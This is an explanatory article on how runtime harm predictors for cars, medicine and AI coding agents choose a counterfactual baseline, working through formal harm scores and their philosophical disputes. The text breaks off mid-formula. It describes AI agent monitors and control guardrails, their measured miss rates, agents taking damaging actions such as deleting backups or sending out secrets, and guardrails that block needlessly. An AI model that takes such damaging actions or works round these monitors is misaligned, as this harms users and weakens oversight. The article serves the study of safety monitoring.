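# Choosing the Counterfactual Baseline for Runtime Harm Predictors

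## What a runtime harm predictor does and why it needs a baseline

A runtime harm predictor monitors a person or another system at work and estimates the harm of a proposed action before it takes effect. If the estimated harm is high enough, the predictor warns someone, blocks the action or substitutes another. Examples include automatic emergency braking in cars and software that checks what AI agents are about to do when they write code and run commands on people's computers. Roboticists usually call such systems safety filters, shields or runtime assurance. People who build software agents (language models that act through tools such as email or a command line) tend to call them guardrails or monitors.

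To call an action harmful is usually to imply that something else could have happened and would have been better. That something else is the baseline: the alternative course against which the predictor measures the proposed action. It might be doing nothing, carrying on as before, taking the best route still open, or doing what people have done in similar cases. The same action can look like a rescue against one of these and an injury against another, so the choice matters, and designers often make it without saying so. (In machine-learning papers "baseline" more often means a rival system in an experiment, which is a different thing.)

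### From proposal to decision

Runtime harm predictors all follow much the same steps. When a person or system proposes an action, the predictor forecasts the outcome, computes a score from the forecast and compares the score with a preset threshold. If the score reaches the threshold, the predictor intervenes. Otherwise, the action goes ahead.

*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime harm predictor for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agent proposes one or more candidate actions. For each candidate, a language model serving as a world model predicts in words what the screen will show next and how the action will affect the rest of the task. It then lists the safety policies that these outcomes would break, and a fixed rule turns the list into a single number. Any candidate whose number is at or below a threshold is eligible to run. If none is,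 the world model returns an explanation of the risk, and the agent revises its plan and tries again, up to a maximum number of attempts.

Systems differ most in the last step. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a mathematical study of guardrails for tool-using agents, gives the guardrail three options: allow the action, block it, or substitute another. Its basic model assumes that a block has no effect on the outside world. That is reasonable for an unsent email, but a moving car keeps moving when its computer withholds every command. A robot's filter therefore needs an alternative to withholding commands. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a filter that leaves acceptable commands alone and modifies or replaces unsafe ones.

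Emergency braking is the clearest example from robotics. The proposed action is whatever the driver is doing, usually continuing to drive. The system detects an imminent collision, warns the driver and then applies the brakes. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* sets out how US regulators will test this on most vehicles built from September 2029. In the test with a stopped car ahead, the measured approach begins five seconds from collision, or about 111 metres away at 80 km/h. The approaching car must stop without touching the stopped one.

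Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is an example from agentic software. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several of its paid plans have used it by default since August 2026. When the agent tries to delete branches of a code repository, for example, a separate model, the classifier, reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own explanations. As Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, a fast first pass gives a yes-or-no verdict and errs toward blocking, and a slower pass reasons through whatever the first one flagged. The agent receives any refusal along with the reason and usually finds another way. The classifier gives a verdict instead of a numerical score, but the loop is the same.

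A medical harm predictor would check prescriptions. When a doctor entered a dose, the software would predict its effects on that patient and flag the dose or suggest another if the predicted harm was too high. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) tested a decision rule of this kind on a dose-response model they had learned from randomized trial data, though not in clinical use. The standard method, which chooses doses by their average effect, selected needlessly harmful doses, while their method found less harmful ones without reducing efficacy.

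### Why absolute risk can mislead

Absolute risk is the predicted probability of a harmful outcome after an action, with no baseline subtracted. It is the simplest measure to compute, and a monitor can use it directly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes using it in a guardrail. A predictive AI, built to have no goals of its own, estimates the probability that another AI's action will cause harm, and the guardrail rejects the action if that probability exceeds a threshold.

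Suppose an action carries a 10% risk of serious harm. If the alternative carries no risk, the action adds ten percentage points of risk and should have a good reason behind it. If the alternative carries a 40% risk, the action removes thirty points, and blocking it would be a bad mistake. A monitor with a 5% threshold blocks the action in both cases, and one with a 20% threshold allows it in both. No threshold on absolute risk can get both cases right, because the action's absolute risk is 10% in each.

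Richens and colleagues give a medical example in which two treatments have the same death rate but differ in the harm they cause. A disease kills half of those who go untreated. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. The second cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both leave 20% of patients dead, so they have the same absolute risk and the same advantage over no treatment. But the first never kills anyone who would have lived without it, while half of the deaths under the second, or 10% of all patients, are people who would have lived untreated. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour the first. To capture that preference, a monitor has to compare outcomes patient by patient, as the harm formula does.

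*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a later LawZero paper in the same line of work as Bengio and colleagues' proposal, takes the comparative approach. It describes a guardrail that withholds a prediction when releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harmful event too much relative to giving no prediction. According to the paper, this works when withholding is the cautious option; when withholding is itself risky, the threshold needs separate analysis, and a guardrail on actions needs a conservative default to fall back on.

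Absolute risk is sometimes enough, though. It is enough for hard limits, which should hold whatever the alternatives are. Auto mode has a category that Anthropic calls "hard denies", which includes sending code or secrets to an outside party. The classifier is designed never to approve these, so a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Ray's example of a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient is similar, because the guardrail only has to keep a running total. Absolute risk is also enough when a harmless alternative is always available. If not sending an email carries no risk, the extra risk of sending it equals the absolute risk.

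With a hard limit, every available option may eventually exceed the limit, as when the ceiling is 5% and the only choices are 10% and 40%. Blocking is then no longer a safe answer, so someone has to decide in advance what the system does in that case.

### Four things to compare with

Suppose a doctor proposes raising a patient's daily dose of a blood thinner. Too much of the drug causes bleeding and too little allows clots, so every option carries some risk.

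The inaction baseline is what would happen without the proposed action or any replacement. Taken literally, this means the patient gets no blood thinner at all. When doing nothing is undefined or dangerous, designers use a safe fallback, which is a fixed substitute action such as braking or saving a draft. For self-driving cars, *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of stopping safely on the road shoulder.

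Default continuation is what would happen if the current course continued. In this case, the patient would stay on the present dose. It differs from inaction whenever something is already under way. It is the natural baseline for emergency braking, because the danger is that the car will keep its speed and heading.

The best-path baseline compares the doctor's proposal with the safest or most valuable course still available, perhaps a smaller dose increase with an early blood test. An action that improves on the present dose can therefore still count as harmful if something better was possible.

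The human-demonstration baseline is the action or outcome expected of people in comparable situations, based on records of what they did or a model of their behavior. For the patient, this is what clinicians gave to similar patients. The baseline is attractive when good records exist, but it includes people's bad habits as well as their good ones.

None of these baselines is correct in general. Richens and colleagues suggest using a placebo to assess what harm a medicine does, and standard clinical policy to assess whether a doctor's decision was negligent, even though the drug and the patient could be identical in both cases.

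### How far ahead, and what happens next

Besides a baseline, the monitor needs a horizon, which is how far ahead it counts outcomes. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that sets up a coding project by changing the Python version that the whole computer uses. The project now runs, so the action looks harmless over a horizon of one step. Later, package managers and other critical services that relied on the old version stop working, and recovery may require reinstalling the system.

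With a longer horizon, the monitor must assume how everyone will behave after the proposed action or the baseline action. This assumed behaviour is the continuation policy. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial on control systems, covers monitors that make both the horizon and the continuation policy explicit. They project the path that a backup controller would follow over a finite time and check whether that path stays safe.

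The assumption is harder to get right for software agents, because an agent does something else when its action is refused. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer that OpenAI built for its coding agent Codex. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from internal use, 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. Codex then found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so the alternative to each denied action included what Codex did next. Ray shows formally that once blocking changes what an agent proposes next, records of agents running without a guardrail may not be enough to determine how many errors the guarded system will make.

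### Errors need an outside standard

A monitor can fail in two ways. It can allow an action it should have stopped (a missed harm) or flag an action that was acceptable (a false alarm). A reference standard, fixed in advance, determines which actions are acceptable and which should be stopped.

Reducing missed harms usually increases false alarms, and vice versa. Auto mode's fast first pass missed 6.6% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the slower pass cut false alarms to 0.4%, but missed harms rose to 17%. The figures for missed harms are rough because there were only 52 cases. Ray shows that when blocking does not affect what comes next, the information a predictor uses sets the lowest possible false-alarm rate for each rate of missed harms. Better information can lower that limit, and a forecast of the alternative is one candidate.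 It could distinguish the two 10% actions above, which have the same absolute risk.

An audit can show that a monitor's baseline is wrong only if the audit's reference standard is independent of that baseline. Suppose a hospital defines harm as doing worse than its clinicians usually do, and also uses their usual practice as the monitor's baseline. If the usual dose is too high, the monitor will pass it and the audit will count no missed harms. The audit might still catch a bad forecast, but it can't reveal that usual practice was the wrong comparison. If the audit also uses the monitor's forecasts, it can't detect errors in those either.

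The braking standard avoids this circle because testers can observe whether the cars touch. To check for false alarms, they use a steel plate of the kind that covers holes in the road, and the vehicle fails if it brakes by itself at 0.25 g or more beyond what manual braking would produce. Outcomes in software are rarely so clear, and researchers often rely on human judgement. For *AgentGuard* (2026), a guardrail for coding agents, three reviewers independently classed the guardrail's effect on each of 300 runs as beneficial, neutral or adverse.

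Human judgement can be a weak standard too. Trębacz and colleagues found that the Codex reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. They count the other 0.9% as friction, even if the user had approved something dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and changed one permission prompt in each session to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. OpenAI's staff may well be more careful than hired testers, and Trębacz and colleagues did use separate, synthetic cases to count missed harms, but a user's approval is still a poor test of whether an action is safe.

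Many current monitors state no baseline. Auto mode checks an action against block rules, exceptions and what the user authorised. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for computer-using agents, labels each action allowed, unrelated or unsafe. SafePred scores policy violations. None of the three has a step that estimates what would happen if the agent didn't take the action. Anthropic writes that whether auto mode's 17% miss rate is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against", but it is comparing auto mode with other ways of supervising an agent, not one action with another.

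The evidence is also uneven. Auto mode and the Codex reviewer are in daily use. The results for SafePred come from benchmarks, as do those for *DreamGuard* (2026), another guardrail that predicts what an agent's actions will lead to. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) covers safety filters around systems that are still learning, so it is as relevant to training as to monitoring. LawZero's comparative guardrail is so far a formal argument resting on assumptions, and no deployed system uses it.

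## Writing the comparison as a harm score

Once a monitor has forecast the results of an action and of its baseline, it needs a rule for turning the two forecasts into a harm score. The best-known rule comes from the counterfactual comparative account of harm in moral philosophy, under which an action harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off, on balance, had nobody performed it. Richens and colleagues turned this rule into a formula for the harm score, but their baseline is a default action chosen to suit the question, which need not be inaction.

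### The formula

Suppose someone takes action a in circumstances x, and the outcome is y. The harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

Here ā is the default action, and Y(ā) is the outcome it would have had. The sum runs over every value y′ that this outcome could have taken, and becomes an integral if outcomes are continuous. P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y) is the probability of y′ given the facts of the real case, including its outcome. U is utility, a number for how good an action and its outcome are for the person affected. The max equals the difference in utility if the default would have been better, and zero otherwise. Swapping the two utilities inside the max gives the benefit, b.

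The probability has to come from a causal model, a set of equations that calculate the outcome of any action from the circumstances and from unobserved background factors, such as a patient's genes. If a patient dies after taking a drug, the death makes some of those factors, such as an allergy, more likely. The model keeps these updated probabilities, replaces the drug with the default action, and calculates what would have happened to the same patient.

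A runtime monitor has to decide before there is an outcome, so it averages h over the outcomes it predicts. The result is the expected harm. Richens and colleagues prove that

expected benefit − expected harm = E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x]

where E[U | a, x] is the expected utility of action a in circumstances x. The proof takes a few lines. For any real outcome and any imagined one, either the benefit or the harm is zero, and the other is the gap between the two utilities. Benefit minus harm is therefore always the gap, and the average gap is the difference in expected utility. A monitor that only subtracts one average from another has already set the harm to some people off against the benefit to others.

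### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues' two treatments, which both raise survival from 50% to 80%, show what this netting hides. The causal model behind them has three background factors, all independent of one another: half of patients are robust and recover without help, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% have a fatal allergy to treatment 2. For every 100 patients, the model gives:

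| Compared with no treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Live either way | 50 | 40 |
| Live only because of the treatment | 30 | 40 |
| Die only because of the treatment | 0 | 10 |
| Die either way | 20 | 10 |
| Total survivors with treatment | 80 | 80 |

If survival has a utility of 1 and death 0, both treatments raise expected utility from 0.5 to 0.8, so the difference in averages is 0.3 for each. Under the harm formula, however, treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no expected harm, while treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1.

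Treatment 2 harms the 10 patients who are both robust and allergic, a count that depends on the model's assumption that the two traits are independent. It would harm nobody if only frail patients were allergic, and 20 patients if only robust ones were. Its survival rate would be 80% in every case, so the harm score can't be calculated from trial results alone.

### How much benefit justifies a harm

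To use the score in a decision, Richens and colleagues subtract a multiple of it from utility: V = U − λh. The multiplier λ is the harm aversion, and setting it to zero gives ordinary expected utility. When λ is positive, a harm is worth causing only if the benefit is at least 1 + λ times as large. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 whatever the value of λ, and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so treatment 1 is better whenever λ is positive. If treatment 1 is unavailable, treatment 2 is still better than no treatment as long as λ is below 3.

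Richens and colleagues applied this rule to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, in their dose-response test. The model predicts how much a daily dose reduces symptoms, and the baseline was a dose of zero. With no harm aversion, the best dose was 19.3 mg a day. With λ at 100, the highest value they tried, it fell to 17.3 mg. They also found that harm rises steeply just below the dose with the greatest average effect. Giving up 0.2% of the effect halves the expected harm, and giving up 2% removes 90% of it.

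In these results, utility is the improvement in symptoms, so side effects don't count as harm, and a dose harms a patient only if their symptoms improve less than they would have at a dose of zero. The calculation also assumes that part of the random variation in a patient's symptoms is the same at every dose, so it cancels out of the comparison. The general lesson is that the dose with the best average improvement can be a poor choice when a slightly lower dose does nearly as well.

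Harm aversion differs from risk aversion. In another of their examples, Alice has $80 in the stock market, with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the stake by anything up to 20, cancel the investment and return the $80, or make a clever trade that adds a certain $10 to whatever she would have got. The default is to leave the investment alone. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the $10 trade, whatever the size of the penalty, and cancels the investment if the penalty is large enough. Its penalty includes the market's own swings, which Alice would have faced anyway. An assistant that penalises harm makes the $10 trade if λ, the weight on harm, is above about 12. Below that, the penalty is too weak to protect her, and the assistant multiplies her stake by 20.

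For this disease, penalising deaths after treatment 2 more than deaths after treatment 1 works without a causal model. But Richens and colleagues prove that any objective based only on circumstances, actions and outcomes will favour a needlessly harmful action after some change in the environment, as long as the possible utilities of the default and at least two other actions overlap. Their proof constructs environments in which every action has the same outcome rates, but different people suffer the bad outcomes. The objective doesn't reflect this difference, even though it changes which action is more harmful. The theorem shows that such a change exists but doesn't establish how likely one is in practice. It is still a good reason to retest a monitor trained on human ratings when it moves to a new setting.

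### The same death against different defaults

Richens and colleagues let the user choose the default, just as the designer of a trial chooses the control group. Their appendix varies the default for the same disease. In the table, the score is the probability that the patient would have lived under the default action. The scores of 0.6 and 0.5 follow from their model, in which treatment 1 works for 60% of frail patients and half of allergic patients are robust.

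| What happened before the patient died | Default action | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor gave treatment 1 | No treatment | 0 |
| A doctor gave nothing, though guidelines required treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | 0.6 |
| A doctor followed guidelines and gave treatment 2 | No treatment | 0.5 |
| A doctor followed guidelines and gave treatment 2 | Treatment 2 | 0 |
| A bystander with no duty of care gave nothing | No treatment | 0 |

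The negligent doctor and the bystander did the same thing, and the patient died in both cases. Only the doctor had a duty to treat, and that duty has to enter the calculation through the default because it can't be derived from the formula.

Other researchers have chosen defaults that suit their own applications. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) uses the human expert deciding alone as the default. The system does harm only when an expert who would have been right without it gets the answer wrong with it. The method searches for system settings that keep the average harm below a limit the user chooses.

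An operator who is free to choose the default could wait for the score and then pick whichever default makes it smallest. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes charging for the side effects of software agents, roughly as an insurer would. To guard against this manipulation, a contract names the safe default for each action in advance, and the operator can't change it after seeing the charge. The safe default is the option that serves the same intent with the least outside commitment.

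### Withheld gifts and second robbers

The philosopher Ben Bradley wanted to replace the notion of harm with better-behaved ones, and he singled out two problems as very serious (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, 2022).

One is the omission problem. Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs and decides against it. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, so under the bare comparative account Alice has harmed him, even though she has only failed to benefit him. Richens and colleagues solve this by comparing her action with a default action. Alice owes Bob nothing, so the default is that she keeps the clubs, and her harm score is zero. If she were a shop clerk and Bob had already paid, the default would be handing them over, and keeping them would be harmful.

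The other problem is preemption. Alice steals Bob's clubs. If she had not, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Bob ends up without clubs either way, so the comparison gives Alice's theft a harm score of zero, which seems absurd.

Richens and colleagues propose path-specific harm, which counts an action's effects only along chosen causal routes. Alice's theft of Bob's clubs affects him directly, and also indirectly by preventing Eve's theft. To measure the direct harm, the analyst imagines that Alice did not steal the clubs but keeps Eve's actual behaviour fixed. Eve stole nothing, so Bob keeps his clubs in the imagined case, and Alice has therefore harmed him. The same method can correct for a badly run trial in which the untreated patients received extra care. Blocking the causal route from treatment to extra care isolates the drug's effect.

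Preemption can arise in practice wherever several agents work on the same system. Suppose two coding agents are each about to delete the only backup of a database. If the monitor's baseline includes the second agent's deletion, the first deletion makes no difference and scores zero, so the monitor allows it. But if the monitor also checks the second agent and would stop it, blocking the first deletion would save the backup. The fix in this case is to include the monitor's own later decisions in the continuation policy.

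### A default utility in place of a default action

Beckers and colleagues keep the idea of a default but apply it to how well off the person is. In their account, an action harms someone if the outcome is worse than a default utility and the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. The default utility depends on the context, and reasonable people may dispute it. They take their definition of "caused" from Halpern's work on causation, which lets the analyst hold some facts as they really were while changing the action. This handles the second robber without requiring the analyst to choose a path. The analyst can hold fixed that Eve stole nothing, and then Bob would have kept his clubs if Alice had left them alone. In the gift case, the default is Bob's utility without clubs, and he never falls below it.

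*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) turns this comparison into an amount. Let u be the utility of the real outcome, u′ the utility of a better alternative and d the default utility. The harm is the largest value of max{0, min(d, u′) − u} across the alternatives. Because the min caps u′ at d, missing out on utility above the default doesn't count as harm.

The choice of d can reverse a recommendation. In one of their examples, a drug keeps a patient stable, with a utility of 0.5. Surgery would fully cure the patient, with a utility of 1, but has a small probability p of causing death, with a utility of 0. If the default is full health, the drug's harm is 0.5 and the expected harm of surgery is p, so surgery is less harmful. If the patient has lived with the drug for years and the default is 0.5, the drug's harm is zero and the expected harm of surgery is 0.5p, so a monitor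 that minimises harm would recommend against surgery.

The result also depends on which alternatives the model includes. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that finds a stationary car ahead and steers into a safety fence, slightly injuring its driver, Bob. Hitting the stationary car would have injured him badly. The formula from Richens and colleagues scores the manoeuvre as pure benefit if the default action is not to intervene. Beckers and colleagues count it as harm if the default utility is no injury, but not as what they call strict harm, because the only other option the manufacturer built in was worse. Bob says he could have steered clear if the car had alerted him. If he is right, and the model includes alerting him as an option, the harm becomes strict.

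### What each side says against the other

Beckers and colleagues object that the score can never count the default action as harmful. If the default is the guideline treatment, a doctor who follows the guidelines gets a score of zero even when the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that no action is harmful compared with itself, just as no drug is more effective than itself, and that measuring what the drug did requires comparing it with no treatment.

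Beckers and colleagues also complain that path-specific harm lets the modeller tailor the result, since nothing in the method determines which routes to count. Two examples from Richens and colleagues illustrate the difficulty. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. The causal structure is the same, but most people would say that Alice harmed Bob only in the robbery. Richens and colleagues count only the direct route for the robbery and every route for the shooting. They regard the choice as part of the question, as it is in other causal studies. That is reasonable for an analyst looking back at one case, but a monitor scores thousands of actions without anyone to consult, so its designers need a rule for choosing the routes.

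Richens and colleagues offer their own counterexamples to Halpern's definition. In one, a soldier is drowning and his officer doesn't attempt a rescue. An enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier, but a second sharpshooter would have killed him if the officer had tried, so the officer couldn't have saved him. Halpern's definition still counts the officer as having harmed the soldier, because it lets the analyst hold fixed that the second sharpshooter never fired, and the rescue then succeeds. In another case, Alice steals money from Bob and a sympathetic colleague replaces all of it. Bob is back at his default utility, so the theft doesn't count as harm. Raising the default enough to make the theft count would mean that Bob was entitled to more money than he ever had.

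The two sides also disagree about the two treatments. Beckers and colleagues calculate in *Quantifying Harm*, expanded in 2026, that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. They take being cured as the default utility and compare each treatment with every alternative at once. Of the 20% of patients who die on treatment 1, four in five would have lived on treatment 2, which gives the 16%. Every death on treatment 2 counts as harm because the drug killed the patient before the disease could. Richens and colleagues object that treatment 1 leaves no patient worse off than no treatment would. Doctors usually call a drug less effective, not harmful, when another would have worked better for some patients. Calculating the 16% also requires knowing which treatment would have worked for each patient, and a doctor choosing between them may have no way to find out.

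Beckers and colleagues answer that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so doing nothing would rank above treatment 2 even though 30 more patients in every 100 would die. Under Richens and colleagues' full rule, this happens only when λ is above 3, because the rule also includes the benefit. But the objection is decisive against a monitor that ignores the benefit and blocks any action whose expected harm exceeds a threshold.

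Under the default-utility account, a monitor has to search through all the alternatives and all the facts it might hold fixed, and in the worst case the time needed probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. Richens and colleagues point out that the options for a continuous dose can't be listed one by one. Beckers and colleagues reply that most practical models will be small, and that it is often enough to test whether the outcome would have differed without the action. A single named default is much easier to work with for a monitor that has to answer in a fraction of a second, but neither account is meant to settle which default to name.

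### Averages, head counts and circles

Some statisticians doubt that anyone needs case-by-case harm. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reanalyse a hypothetical drug that Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl had used to argue the opposite. Among men, the drug cuts deaths by 28 percentage points on average, yet a counterfactual analysis shows that it kills 21% who would otherwise have lived. Sarvet and Stensrud split the men by whether they would have chosen the drug. It cuts deaths by 70 points among those who would have and raises them by 70 among those who wouldn't, so the averages within these groups reveal the harm. They prove that, given the same data, analysing averages and analysing counterfactuals always lead to the same conclusion about whether there is detectable harm.

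This is an argument for giving a monitor better information about each case. A test for the allergy to treatment 2 would show, without a counterfactual, survival falling from 50% to zero among allergic patients. However, agreeing on whether harm exists does not settle how much there is, and without such a test the averages for treatments 1 and 2 remain identical.

A rule based on counting cases can also allow a switch from A to B and from B to C, but not from A directly to C. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, imagine patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made them ill. Without treatment, one in six dies within a year and the rest stay as they are. On strong antibiotics, half recover with side effects and half develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis. On weak antibiotics, one in six recovers without side effects and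 the rest develop a less resistant form. If a new treatment is acceptable whenever it harms no more people than it helps, a doctor can switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then from strong to weak. But weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds of patients worse off than no treatment, so switching directly from no treatment to weak antibiotics is unacceptable under the same rule.

The circle appears because a head count treats a small loss the same as a large one and because the baseline moves with each switch. Richens and colleagues' score weights each loss by its size. If the default also stays fixed, every option gets a single number, so the options can't form a circle. A monitor that counts harmed cases and resets its baseline after every approved change can still produce one.

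### What the specification has to fix

Before anyone can compute or audit a harm score, the monitor's specification has to settle the following:

- The outcome measure, meaning whose outcomes count and how much worse one is than another. Ranking outcomes from best to worst isn't enough if the monitor will average them. Sawant and Stensrud give two sets of utilities that respect the same ranking of tuberculosis outcomes and put the three options in exactly opposite orders.
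- The baseline, named in advance as an action or as a level of utility. If the score leaves out effects that pass through other people or agents, the specification should say which.
- The continuation policy for both the proposed action and the baseline, including what other agents would do and what the monitor itself would block.
- The horizon. Richens and colleagues' version for a series of treatments compares only the next step's result with that of the standard treatment. Damage that appears two steps later lowers the patient's total reward but never enters the harm term, because by then the comparison starts from a patient who is already worse off.
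- Whether the monitor averages harms or counts them case by case. Case-by-case scores also come in two kinds, which *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the harm rate, the share of people an action leaves worse off, and the harm value, the size of the expected loss. An action that slightly inconveniences many people has a high rate and a low value, and one that very occasionally kills someone may have the reverse.

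## Comparing with inaction or a fixed safe fallback

Doing nothing is the simplest baseline to specify. A monitor that uses it measures how much worse the outcome would be if the system took the action than if it did nothing. The designers first have to decide what doing nothing means for their system, which is often less obvious than it sounds.

### What doing nothing means in practice

"Doing nothing" can mean zero torque, holding still or braking. Only zero torque, where the motors stop pushing, is literally inaction. The other two are safe fallbacks, because the robot has to do something to achieve them. With zero torque, a wheeled robot on a flat floor rolls to a halt, but an arm holding a heavy part may drop it. Holding still keeps the arm where it is, but this takes power and a working controller, and it is the wrong choice if the arm is pinning somebody's hand. Braking suits most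 vehicles, unless a lorry is close behind.

For a software agent, doing nothing usually means that the monitor refuses the tool call. A refusal is close to true inaction, because an email isn't sent or a file stays in place. But refusing a call halfway through a task can still do damage. If an agent has deleted customer records from one database and the monitor then stops it from writing them to another, the records are lost. Saving a draft is a gentler fallback because it keeps the agent's work and lets a person decide.

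In medicine, the meaning of "inaction" depends on who is not acting. Judging a doctor's prescription means comparing it with no treatment. But when a decision-support program withholds an alert, the doctor carries on with the original plan, so that plan is the baseline for judging the alert. A specification that says only "inaction" doesn't make clear which baseline to use.

The case for this baseline is mostly practical. It can be as short as "don't send the email", and applying it takes no model of what an ideal agent or a typical person would do instead. If the designers write it down before the monitor goes into service, nobody can change it later to excuse a bad action. The baseline also separates the harm an action adds from harm that would have happened anyway. For example, a patient with advanced cancer may have a high chance of dying within the year whichever painkiller the doctor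 picks. A monitor that subtracts the risk of death without the painkiller won't attribute the cancer's risk to the drug.

### Counting only what an output adds

LawZero's comparative guardrail, set out in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, is the most exact version of this idea. The guardrail applies to a predictor that answers questions with probabilities, so the action it reviews is the release of an answer. The designers first describe a harmful event H in ordinary language. One of the paper's examples is severe mental-health harm to some number of users who were healthy when they started talking to a chatbot.

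The predictor then estimates the probability of H twice, once with the answer released and once with it withheld. The rule for handling every other question stays the same in both estimates. The score is

Δ = max{0, logit P(H | c, release q) − logit P(H | c, withhold)}

Here q is the answer, c is the context (typically the question and perhaps earlier exchanges), and logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)). If Δ reaches a threshold α, the system returns a "no prediction" symbol instead of the answer. Publishing a forecast can change what it forecasts, as when a forecast of a bank run causes one, so the system looks for a q that would still be roughly accurate once released.

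A change in log-odds reflects the factor by which the odds of harm multiply, not the number of additional people harmed. Suppose releasing one answer raises the risk of harm from 0.1% to 1%. The log-odds of harm rise by about 2.3, from −6.91 to −4.60. If releasing another answer raises the risk from 40% to 49%, the log-odds rise by 0.37, from −0.41 to −0.04. With α set at 1, the guardrail withholds the first answer and releases the second. Yet in 1,000 releases of each kind, the first would add 9 harmful outcomes and the second would add 90.

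This is a sensible way to count some harms. If H is an AI system escaping human control, the risk without the answer should be tiny, and a tenfold rise suggests that the answer is the problem. It works badly when harm is already likely. An α of 1 lets the odds grow about 2.7 times, so the risk could rise from 0.1% to about 0.27%, or from 40% to about 64%. A designer who cares about the number of people harmed should also cap the difference in probability.

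Very small probabilities are also hard to estimate, and errors in them change the score a lot. Mistaking a risk of 1 in 10,000 for 1 in 1,000 shifts the log-odds by 2.3, enough to cause a false alarm. To keep the scores finite, the paper replaces any probability below a small floor with the floor itself. This limits the problem, but the guardrail then cannot detect changes entirely below the floor.

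The max in the formula means that an answer that prevents harm scores zero, the same as an answer that makes no difference. The guardrail will release a life-saving answer, but it has no way of registering that withholding one would be a mistake. This is the reason for the paper's restriction to settings where withholding is the cautious option, which excludes a chatbot whose user describes the symptoms of an overdose. (The paper also sets a separate limit on the whole run of answers, since many small increases can add up.)

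### A threshold on total risk

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that applies a fixed threshold C to absolute risk, without comparing that risk to the risk of inaction or a fixed safe fallback.

Most of the paper is about how to estimate harm cautiously enough to trust the result when nobody knows exactly how the world works. The guardrail keeps a collection of theories, each with a probability that reflects how well it fits the evidence so far. It discards those that are too implausible compared with their rivals and takes the highest harm probability among the rest. Bengio and his co-authors prove that, if the collection includes the true theory and the cut-off is low enough, this figure is very likely to be at least as high as the true risk.

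The table compares this rule with LawZero's on the two answers above and on a third that reduces the risk. To isolate the difference between the rules, it assumes that both guardrails use the true probabilities.

| Risk if withheld | Risk if released | Change in risk | Δ | Absolute threshold, C = 5% | Log-odds threshold, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | +0.9 points | 2.31 | Release | Withhold |
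| 40% | 49% | +9 points | 0.37 | Withhold | Release |
| 40% | 10% | −30 points | 0 | Withhold | Release |

The two rules disagree on every row. On the second row, the log-odds threshold allows the largest increase in the table. On the third, the absolute threshold blocks an improvement, which is the mistake described earlier. Neither rule is safe where the background risk is high, although the log-odds rule at least allows an improvement.

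In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues tested an absolute threshold with an agent that plays a gambling machine with ten levers, whose average payouts it has to learn. A game lasts up to 25 pulls, but it ends early if a payout above a set limit makes the machine explode or if the guardrail rejects all ten levers. Over 10,000 games per setting, a guardrail that kept a wide range of theories rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely caused an explosion and earned little, while one that kept very few rejected little and the machine often exploded.

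The agent loses some reward by ending the game, but doing so can't cause an explosion, so the experiment has a built-in inaction baseline with harm fixed at zero. A moving car has no equivalent harmless option. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an unsolved problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

### Pricing an email against a saved draft

Software agents often have a natural fallback that is better than a flat refusal. The insurance-style scheme in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* assigns one to each action by contract. "Send email" becomes "save draft", "execute trade" becomes a trade on paper only, and "drop table", which deletes part of a database, becomes a log entry describing the proposed deletion. The price of an action, which the paper calls its toll, is

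c(a) = ρ(L after a, then π) − ρ(L after a₀, then π)

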